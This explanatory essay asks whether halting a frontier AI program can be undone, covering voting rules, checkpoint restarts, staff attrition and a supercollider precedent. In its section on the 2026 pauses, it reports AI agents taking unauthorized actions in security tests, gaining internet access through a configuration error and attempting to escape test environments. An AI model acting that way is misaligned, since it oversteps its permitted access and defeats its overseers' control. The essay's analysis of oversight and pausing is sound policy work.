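# Hidden irreversibilities of pausing a frontier AI development program

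## Why pausing is treated as the reversible choice

A frontier AI program is the people, computers, money and methods an organization uses to build the most capable AI models of the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each run one. The program's central work is the training run, one continuous process in which many chips adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, which uses a broad mass of data, and later stages fit the model for particular uses. During the run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, from which they can continue training. Deployment, or release, means putting a model into use inside or outside the organization.

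Companies run today's leading AI programs, and a chief executive can order a halt and cancel it days later. In a joint lab, a frontier AI program that several states own and govern together, the governments would have to vote, so the founders would need to settle in advance how many votes each kind of decision takes. No joint lab exists yet, but drafters of treaties have outlined several. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe three: a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, a Multinational AGI Consortium and an "international joint AI lab". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task people can.) Under all three plans, only the joint lab could build models above some threshold of computing power or risk.

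A pause, or halt, is a deliberate stop to some or all of a program's work, with the intention of being able to resume. Pauses vary in scope. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) asked for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and left other research and existing products alone. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a broader pause once a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would stop training that model, stop developing and deploying similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related publications. In November 2026, Anthropic took a narrower step and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is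 Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

### The argument for unequal thresholds

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can no longer monitor or recall the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) weighs this loss against the benefits of open release. A developer can more easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back a weapon the model has already helped someone build, or regain control of a system that has escaped.

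From this many people draw a conclusion about voting rules. They seldom write the argument out in full, but it has four steps:

1. A group should require more agreement for an act it cannot undo than for one it can.
2. A group cannot undo the release of a dangerous model.
3. A group can undo a halt, by resuming work.
4. So a group should require less agreement for a halt than for a release.

The third step is the one under test. It looks so obvious that writers rarely defend it.

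The first step has support from the theory of voting. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, study an electorate that votes again and again between staying in a union, which leaves the question open, and leaving, which closes it for good. In every period, leaving would benefit some voters and hurt the rest, and the share who would benefit shifts with events. If voters could reverse both choices, the best policy would be to follow the current majority each time. When leaving is final, staying carries an extra value, because it preserves the chance to choose later with better knowledge. Economists call this option value. The electorate should then leave only if the share of winners reaches one half plus the option value, Δ, which solves

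Δ = δ · E[max(0, Δ + ½ − p)]

Here p is the share of voters who would gain from leaving in a given period, E is the average over all the values p might take, and δ is the weight voters put on the next period compared with this one. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent and δ is 0.9, the threshold is about 76 percent. If voters are impatient, with a δ of 0.5, it drops to about 59 percent.

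Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. They acknowledge the usual complaint that supermajorities (voting thresholds above one half, such as two thirds) let a minority impose the status quo on everyone else. In an earlier paper, *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) let voters learn more about their own preferences before a second vote on an irreversible project, and they too find that the best rule is a supermajority. Surprisingly, they also find that society is sometimes better off without the option to postpone.

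These results make a good case for a high bar on release, but a weaker one for a low bar on halting. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, voters who stay in the union can leave next year on the same terms, and all of the option value comes from being able to do so. The closest counterpart in an AI program is holding back a finished model while the researchers keep working. A halt sends the researchers home or moves them to other tasks. Whether it preserves options in the same way depends on whether the program can resume next year where it left off, which voting theory cannot settle.

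### Two proposals that use the rule

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes safeguards for a hypothetical program under direct US government control. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the halt would require progressively more senior approval, perhaps starting with a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, followed by a referral to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The President could also order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval.

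The precedents come from factories and building sites. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops it, and "stop work" programs allow construction workers to refuse a dangerous job. Hastings-Woodhouse considers one objection to such an easy halt, that an insider could use it for sabotage, and replies that the need for senior approval after the first hour limits the damage. That is a reasonable answer for a one-hour halt, but it does not address the effects of a six-month halt.

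Moving forward is much harder under this design. The technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going on is safe, before and after pretraining, before internal use of the model, and before the model gains access to new systems or data. The board must then approve by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse also calls these points checkpoints, but they are unrelated to saved copies of a model. The general principle, which is close to the first step of the argument, is that less risky, reversible decisions need a simple majority and those that may be irreversible need a supermajority. The second group includes "resuming model training after a pause", so one worried engineer can start a halt that only a supermajority of the board can end.

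The other proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is for a joint lab. William MacAskill calls it "Intelsat for AGI" after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. A few major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members.

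MacAskill would also spread the lab's data centers across the founding countries, with half of them in the United States, and fit them with kill switches that the leadership of every founding member can use. This is meant to guard against American defection, such as an attempt to seize the data centers once AGI exists. MacAskill does not present the switches as a way of voting for a pause, but if one government can use its switch alone, a single member can stop the machines, while a release needs the consent of six.

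MacAskill assumes that a lab could stop and start more than once. He writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and he would accept an earlier arrival of AGI in exchange for more control over its development, "including the ability to stop and start". Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a related idea, in which the United States pauses frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, so that governments can draft treaties. Both plans could work even if pausing had drawbacks, but only if the program still existed afterwards.

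### Degrees of irreversibility

Most real acts fall somewhere between reversible and irreversible, but the argument for unequal thresholds uses only those two categories. Four degrees of reversibility are enough to classify most acts.

| Degree | Everyday example | What it would mean for a halted AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery at no cost | You pause a film and press play again. | The training run continues from its last saved copy, and nothing but time has gone. |
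| Recovery at a price | A restaurant closes for a season, then has to hire cooks and win back its regulars. | The lab returns to its old level after paying for new staff and equipment. |
| Recovery too late to matter | A runner stops to tie a shoelace and is soon back at full speed, but the others have finished. | The lab regains its old capability after a rival has already moved past it. |
| No recovery | A family burns the only copy of a grandfather's letters. | The member states dissolve the lab and never rebuild it. |

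The terms "restart cost" and "hysteresis" help distinguish the middle rows. Restart cost is the money and time needed to return a halted program to where it stood, beyond the delay itself. Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone, as when a factory stays shut after demand recovers. A program can show hysteresis even when someone has the means to restart it, because nobody chooses to do so.

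Releases also vary in how reversible they are. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 on public sale. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from it and a sister model, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Anthropic could withdraw and restore the model because the weights had never left its control. The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for published weights and for harm already done, and weaker for a model on the developer's own servers. If the third step also holds only in part, the choice of voting rule depends on how reversible a release is compared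 with a pause.

### Costs that writers list but seldom follow up

The debate over AI pauses often covers the harms of pausing, but writers seldom ask whether those harms are irreversible. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer might lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, weaken its market position and attract bad publicity. They treat these losses as reasons companies may refuse to pause, and do not ask which losses would outlast the pause. They even suggest setting a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, which would lengthen the pause and give any lasting damage more time to build up.

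In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If the talks fail, Lifland thinks American developers should resume, as slowly as they can without losing to China. That fallback works only if the programs can still resume at close to their old strength. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general halt. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology promises great benefits, and that careful developers can build it safely. Only the first reason is relevant to whether a halted program could regain its place.

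Formal work makes the same assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, the work of making models more capable. The speed of capability research depends on the computing power assigned to it and the capability of the lab's current models, neither of which shrinks during a pause. In Gan's main scenario, computing power quadruples every year even while the lab waits, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late and can use the rest for safety. Gan does limit the delay to twelve months, as a stand-in for the lead over a rival. But the equations leave out staff, investors and forgetting, so by construction the lab loses nothing by restarting.

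Lawmakers have given little thought to restarts. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system in some circumstances, and none sets out completely when operation may resume.

A halted program might fail to recover fully in at least six ways. Research on most of them comes from other industries, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

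- **Staff:** Researchers and engineers with other offers may leave during the halt and not come back.
- **Funders:** Investors, lenders or member governments may withdraw money that they will not commit a second time.
- **Hardware:** Chips lose value as newer ones arrive, whether or not anyone is using them.
- **Know-how:** Teams may lose tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by working together and have never written down.
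- **Rivals:** A halt uses up the program's lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the capability the program has now.
- **Decision rules:** If ending a halt takes more votes than starting one, a program can stay halted after the reason for the halt has gone.

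## What stops and what keeps running when AI training is halted

Engineers stop and restart training runs all the time. Chips and cables fail often in a cluster of many thousands, so labs have written software that lets a run resume where it left off. This is probably one reason people think a halt is easy to undo. But a run is only one part of a program, and a lab can restore it perfectly even if the rest of the program has changed.

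### Saving and resuming a run

A checkpoint holds what the next step of training depends on, starting with the weights. Someone who only wanted to use the model would need nothing else. To go on training it, engineers also need the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns the model's errors on each batch of data into small changes to the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight:

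m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then updates the weight w:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The gradient g measures how much the error on the latest batch would change if w changed slightly. m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The learning rate η sets how far the weight moves, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in a run.) With typical settings of 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 for β₂, m covers roughly the last 10 batches and v the last 20. If engineers restored only the weights, both averages would restart from zero and the first updates would depend on just one or two batches, which can disrupt training. But the averages recover within a few dozen batches, so losing them would rarely ruin a run.

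The checkpoint also records how far the run has got, because the learning rate usually follows a schedule. It records which data the model has already seen, because the run might otherwise repeat some documents and skip others. Finally, it stores the random seeds, the starting numbers for the computer's "random" choices, such as the order of the documents. The seeds help engineers replay a stretch of training when looking for a fault.

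A checkpoint takes up little space. With the Adam optimizer, it holds three numbers per weight, including the weight itself. At four bytes each, a model with a trillion weights has a checkpoint of about 12 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A lab can therefore keep a halted run for years at almost no cost. If the lab plans the stop, it can save a checkpoint just beforehand and lose no work. After an unexpected crash, it loses on average half the work done between two checkpoints.

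To resume training, engineers need the checkpoint file, enough chips with fast connections between them, the training code, and the data in the same order as before. They load a share of the checkpoint onto each chip, run a few steps, and check that the model's error continues from its old level. This is routine after a weekend's pause, but several things may have changed after a year.

During a year-long pause, a lab will update its chip drivers, mathematical libraries and own code. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a library that adds the same numbers in a different order gets slightly different sums. Over many training steps, these differences produce a noticeably different model, though usually one that is just as good. A change in how the code reads the data or the checkpoint can do real damage, and engineers may not notice it for some time. They can guard against these changes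 by archiving the whole software environment with the checkpoint, although old software may not run on new chips.

During a pause, the lab may give the cluster's chips to other teams or rent them to customers. To resume the run, it then has to either get them back or divide the checkpoint among fewer chips, in which case the run will take longer. A run with 30 days left on 20,000 chips would need about 60 days on 10,000.

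If engineers halt a run because they suspect it has taught the model something harmful, they have to restart from a checkpoint made before the problem began rather than from the last one. They then have to find that checkpoint and redo the work since then, or abandon the run.

Finally, a paused run can become outdated. If training methods improve during the halt, spending the remaining budget on a new run may well produce a better model than finishing the old one. The lab would then no longer want the old checkpoint, even though it is intact.

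### The layers of a halt

An order to halt can cover anything from a single training run to all research on making models more capable. A lab might stop only pretraining, or only the later stages. The main later stage today is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards its successes. A lab might also stop using its newest models for its own research, or stop releasing them. The table lists these kinds of halt with the mechanisms from the previous section that each is likely to trigger. These pairings are inferences from what each halt leaves running.

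| What stops | What continues | Who or what is idle | Likely mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | All other training, research and sales | Its chips, until other work fills them | Almost none |
| All new pretraining | Later training of existing models, small experiments, sales | The pretraining team and the largest clusters, unless they get other work | Rivals; hardware, if clusters stand empty |
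| Later training stages | Pretraining, small experiments, sales | The teams that refine models, while pretrained models wait unfinished | Rivals; funders, as products run late |
| Internal use of new models for research | Training, and research with older models | Hardly any people, but much automated labor | Rivals |
| Releases | All research and training | Hardly anyone | Funders, as new revenue fails to arrive |
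| All capability research | Safety research and sales of existing models | Most researchers and their chips | Staff, know-how, hardware, rivals and funders |

The table omits the sixth mechanism, decision rules, because it can operate at any layer. This mechanism depends on who has to approve the restart.

A partial halt disrupts a lab less than its size suggests, because the lab can move people and chips to whatever is still running. If it stops pretraining, it can use the same cluster for reinforcement learning or to serve customers. If it stops releases, its researchers' work hardly changes. In the last row, most of these alternatives are gone. The lab can still move some staff and chips to safety research and use more of the chips to serve paying customers, but a joint lab might have no paying customers.

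Outsiders are most likely to overlook a lab's internal use of its models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. If a lab with that ratio switched off all its agents, it would lose most of its working hours without losing any staff. Hours are a crude measure, since much of what agents produce still waits for a person to read it, and the paper finds that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even so, researchers used to directing agents would probably need time to take up the detailed work again.

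A halt that covers only the newest model is milder, since staff can keep using older ones, but it may still matter more than postponing a pretraining run. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay full automation by a median of about two weeks, if a lab kept to this throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. In the same modeling, a single six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they measure delays to different milestones, but they suggest that a longer halt does not necessarily slow a program more.

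### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. Anthropic did so once, and then in November postponed the start of a run. Each company's first pause came after its models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests.

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. By the time of the announcement it had resumed part of this work, and the "two weeks" in the headlines covers only that part. The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned was still on hold, and the company was using smaller runs to observe the models' behavior and test its safeguards.

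The pause's start date is also unclear. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked about it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said by the end of July that the breach had forced the company to pause training. If that was the same pause, some training had been on hold for nearly three weeks when the announcement came.

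OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the security incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, but said that the pause would affect later releases. The only overhead 刘 quantifies is the computing power used by the new monitoring system, which OpenAI put at about 20 percent of that used by the model activity it monitors. This overhead will continue after the pause, but it results from making training safer rather than from stopping, since a lab that introduced the same monitoring without pausing would incur it too.

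The second pause came a month later. On September 26, Kahn reported that the security upgrades made after the first incident had proved insufficient (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, which are two layers of the table. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, but did not announce this until October 23 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). By then it had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

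OpenAI restarted training twice, and the second restart took less than two weeks. The training was not quite the same afterward, because tasks that had relied on a live internet connection would have needed a substitute or had to be dropped. The episode also shows that a lab can resume too early, since the first round of fixes failed. Three days before the second restart, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was thus raising its own standard for resuming during a pause. It apparently could meet that standard within days, but a joint lab that raised its standard by treaty might find it harder to lower again.

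Anthropic's summer pause is less well documented. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, but gives neither exact dates nor a cost. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and would do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In response, the company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks model actions that look like attempts to escape the test environment. About 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April, but this shift began well before the incidents, so the pause cannot explain all of it.

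The postponement that Anthropic announced on November 30 has a different character. It followed no incident, and the company did not interrupt a run. The company wants the extra weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the next model, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the measures that came with it:

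- More than 100 technical employees are moving from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic had already moved dozens of others from the same teams for the indefinite future.
- The company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It has limited the full internal use of one frontier model until it has tested it further.
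- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in capability research.

Smaller research continues, and existing models remain on sale. Amodei expects the research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The company will extend the delay if its safety work has not gone far enough by January, so nothing is yet known about the restart. Amodei did not estimate the delay's financial cost, but StanislavKrym quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 16 percent that day.

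The summer pause also did Anthropic no visible harm. Rojas notes that in the ten weeks or so after it, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Shortly before the November announcement, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is decent evidence that a program can withstand a partial halt of a few weeks, but it does not prove that the halt did no harm. Some of these models may have finished most of their training before the pause began, and the company might have been further along without it.

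### From a few weeks to a year

These recoveries are limited evidence that a pause can be reversed, most obviously because the halts were short. Even the longest of the four lasted only weeks, and most of the mechanisms that could make a pause irreversible take longer than that. A researcher who dislikes a new assignment may put up with it until January, and chips lose little value in 11 days.

The companies also chose when and what to halt, and they had strong reason to choose halts they could recover from. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the industry works out common standards, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). But a company acting alone can also abandon its pause as soon as the pause becomes too damaging. If developers pause only when they expect to recover, nearly all the pauses on record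 will end in recovery, even if a harsher halt would have caused lasting damage.

Outsiders cannot be sure how much stopped. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and be moving its computers to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replies that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that someone inside would expose it. Some Chinese readers had similar doubts about OpenAI in August, and wondered whether labs might cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. No public evidence settles the question. If part of a pause was a normal gap between runs, we can learn even less from its low cost about a true halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the summer pauses a good first step but wants pacing that is predictable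 and verifiable.

The timing may also have reduced the competitive effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down over the same summer, so neither gave the other much chance to pull ahead, although Google and the Chinese developers were not similarly constrained. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international mechanism to slow development, and Axios reports that the signatories thought no lab could risk slowing down alone. The summer pauses are consistent with that view, since neither company slowed down for long without its main rival doing the same.

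The largest difference between the four halts and a year-long stop to all capability research is that during the halts, customers kept paying for existing models and smaller experiments continued in the background. Anthropic, already short of security and alignment staff, could find useful work for 100 people. A vote for the year-long stop would leave far more people to place. A joint lab without commercial products would have no sales to pay them from, so its member governments would have to keep funding a program that was barred from most of the work they founded it to do.

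A halt at a joint lab would also be harder to plan around. Anthropic's staff have a provisional restart date in January, and one company can decide whether to keep it. Researchers at a joint lab would have to wait for several governments to agree, and in the meantime other employers could offer them work that starts immediately.

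## Staff who leave during a halt

A lab that pauses its research still employs its researchers at first, but how many remain when work resumes depends on how long the pause lasts, what they do in the meantime and who else wants to hire them. AI developers compete hard for researchers, and one with no model to train is probably easier to hire away than one in the middle of a training run.

### How a team comes apart

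The likely sequence has five steps:

1. People lose the work they joined to do. A pretraining engineer with no run to watch can tidy code or help another team for a while, but has less reason to stay each month, especially if nobody can name a restart date.
2. Other employers make offers. A lab that is still running can offer higher pay and a project that starts next week.
3. The most employable people go first. Rivals look for the same skills that the lab itself values, so the first to leave are often the ones it would least like to lose.
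4. Colleagues follow. Someone who has moved knows who else on the old team is good, and those who stayed now have fewer strong colleagues and more doubts about the restart.
5. The lab hires replacements, but one newcomer rarely makes up for one leaver. The newcomer has to learn the lab's systems from the remaining staff, who have less time to teach.

Nobody has measured this sequence in a halted AI lab. It is an inference from other employers and from how AI researchers change jobs when their labs are operating normally.

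Mild attrition can break up teams, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 3 percent of the remaining staff leave in each month of a halt, and that everyone is equally likely to leave and decides independently. After n months, the share of staff still there is 0.97ⁿ, and the probability that a ten-person team has lost no one is 0.97¹⁰ⁿ. After six months, the lab still has about 83 percent of its staff, but a given ten-person team has only about a 16 percent chance of being intact. The table extends the example to other lengths of halt and to a lower rate of 1 percent, which stands in for ordinary turnover.

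| Length of halt | Staff left at 1% a month | Team of ten still whole | Staff left at 3% a month | Team of ten still whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 74% | 91% | 40% |
| 6 months | 94% | 55% | 83% | 16% |
| 12 months | 89% | 30% | 69% | 3% |

Even at the lower rate, nearly half of the teams lose someone within six months, so an incomplete team is not a disaster in itself. A running lab hires replacements as people leave, but a halted lab will find this harder because it has little to offer newcomers. More worryingly, at 3 percent a month, about 23 percent of the ten-person teams have lost three or more members after six months.

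The example assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, but if colleagues follow each other, departures will cluster. In the extreme case where people leave only as whole teams, 17 percent of teams would be gone after six months and the rest would be intact. That might be worse for the program, since it can probably replace a few people in each of several teams more easily than it can rebuild its only pretraining team.

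Headcount also doesn't show who has left. Suppose a lab has 100 people, ten of them in high demand. If those ten leave at a rate of 10 percent a month and the other 90 at 2.2 percent, average attrition starts at about 3 percent. After six months the lab has 84 people, about as many as with a uniform 3 percent rate, but only about five of the ten remain.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Physicists went through a much harsher version of this in the 1990s. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a tunnel 54 miles around near Waxahachie, Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to at least $11 billion, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. The staff had plenty of warning that the project might be canceled. The House of Representatives voted to end it in June 1992 and again in June 1993, and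 the Senate rescued it both times, Kevles recounts in *Good-bye to the SSC*. On October 19, 1993, the House voted against it again, 282 to 143, and two days later negotiators from both chambers agreed to close it down.

By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). The laboratory employed about 2,100 scientists, engineers, technicians and other staff. Congress redirected $640 million from that year's construction to an orderly closure, and full-time employees were to receive up to 90 days of termination pay (AIP's *It's Over* (1993)). Between Thanksgiving and Christmas, the laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people.

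Robert White, president of the National Academy of Engineering, chaired a committee that advised Texas on the project's remains. The committee wanted to keep as few as 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers who understood the magnets and computers, so that someone could still operate the equipment if a use for it turned up. It estimated that this would cost no more than $20 million to $30 million a year, or 3 to 5 percent of the closure budget. It also warned that some of the best staff were already leaving and that only a few months remained to act.

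Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reports that the last of the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates left for a new job in mid-June 1995, 20 months after the vote. In October 1994, the journal *Science* had published an estimate that about half of the physicists had found work outside physics. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, could take only a few. Its director, John Peoples, who was also managing the closure, had planned to hire 18 of the collider's 150 high-energy physicists.

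Individual careers varied widely. Fred Gilman, the last physicist to leave, took a named chair at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors, joined a consulting firm and was at the investment company Fidelity within four months of the vote. George Yost, a former leader of the same detector project, taught himself a programming language and hoped to find a permanent physics job. He said that Congress and Texas had "thrown away all the resources, including the most valuable resource, the people".

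The site did no better, although the Department of Energy received 30 or 40 ideas for it and reviewed nine proposals. The best hope was a cancer treatment center that would use protons from the collider's first accelerator, and the government had reserved $65 million for it. In May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay the running costs and ordered the sale of the state's assets there. The following month, trucks began to remove furniture, office equipment and portable buildings for a school science program. These were worth about $2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the project had cost. Twenty years after the vote, Scientific American reported that a chemical manufacturer was using the buildings and that rainwater had collected in the tunnel.

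The project was cancelled with no plan to resume, so the case doesn't show how many physicists would have waited through a pause. The laboratory also dismissed most of its staff, while a halted AI lab would presumably try to keep its own. Still, the case shows that a specialized team can scatter quickly and that many of its members may leave the profession. Those physicists moved on even though physics jobs were scarce; Kevles describes hundreds of young physicists applying for a single faculty post.

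AI researchers who left during a halt would have far more choice of jobs, and most would probably keep doing similar work for another employer. They would be easier to find again than a physicist who has gone into finance, but they would have less reason to come back and would be helping a rival in the meantime.

### The threat of a walkout

Staff can also affect a pause before anyone leaves, if managers expect them to. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* makes this argument about conditional pauses, in which a lab commits itself in advance to stop if certain danger signs appear. Its author professes to know almost nothing about how the labs govern themselves, and assumes that they have hardly planned for such a pause. The argument runs as follows:

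1. A sudden pause would disrupt the work of the people who train frontier models. Some would have to change roles, and some might lose their jobs.
2. These people tend to have high status and long records at the company, so they could rally other employees against the decision.
3. They could also join a competitor and take special skills and inside information with them.
4. A lab that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause, and a lab that pauses anyway loses staff to those that don't.

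The author adds that these departures also harm people outside the paused program. If the reason for pausing is that a certain level of capability is dangerous, it is better for fewer labs to reach that level, and researchers who change employers help more labs reach it.

The precedent is the revolt at OpenAI after the board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the board left. The employees won without changing jobs because their threat was believable. They could move to Microsoft together, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them.

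The dispute was about a dismissal that the board had barely explained, so it is imperfect evidence about a halt. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also stood to lose money because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees would probably resist a pause less if a trusted chief executive announced it and gave clear reasons. The partial pauses of 2026 provoked no public revolt on this scale, but they were short and left most people with work to do.

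The post proposes that a lab warn staff early, either by telling them when it thinks a pause is likely within a year or by running an internal market where employees bet on whether one will happen. The lab could also keep an up-to-date plan of who would do what during a pause. Judging by the collider, early warning may have a drawback, since people who know their work may stop can start looking for another job before it does. A plan that gives each of them something to do seems more useful.

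### The market for AI researchers

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A year later, Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

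Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, followed on August 5, after 27 years at the company. He left with three senior researchers to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. 万 (2026) writes in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* that Google tried hard to keep Dean and, when that failed, planned to invest in the new company. 万 also cites a report that low morale and departures partly caused a delay to the next Gemini model. If that is right, low morale and departures can delay a lab's work even while all its projects are running.

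Chinese developers have had similar trouble keeping staff. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counts more than 100 moves in senior AI posts at large internet companies and leading start-ups over the past year, but describes the tally as incomplete. The highest annual pay packages reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.78 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the team that builds the main models for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent.

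Colleagues following each other would produce that pattern, but so would a determined recruiting drive by Tencent. The severity of the loss is also hard to judge. A headhunter quoted by Tech星球 thinks ByteDance's departures look dramatic mainly because it employs so many AI staff.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, shows how headcount can understate the damage from departures. Its technical report on the V4 model lists almost 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as departed. That is only about 3 percent, but 万 finds that DeepSeek's losses since the second half of 2025 affected all four of its main technical lines, including base models and reasoning. One of the people who left was a central author of its first language model, and another was a main author of its R1 reasoning paper. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company's greatest risk is failing to keep its team stable,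 and that money and other resources are easy to get by comparison.

Pay has risen for less famous researchers too. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an algorithm researcher at a large Chinese company says an ordinary researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million the year before. If pay doubled again during a year-long halt, a lab that froze salaries would end the halt paying half the market rate.

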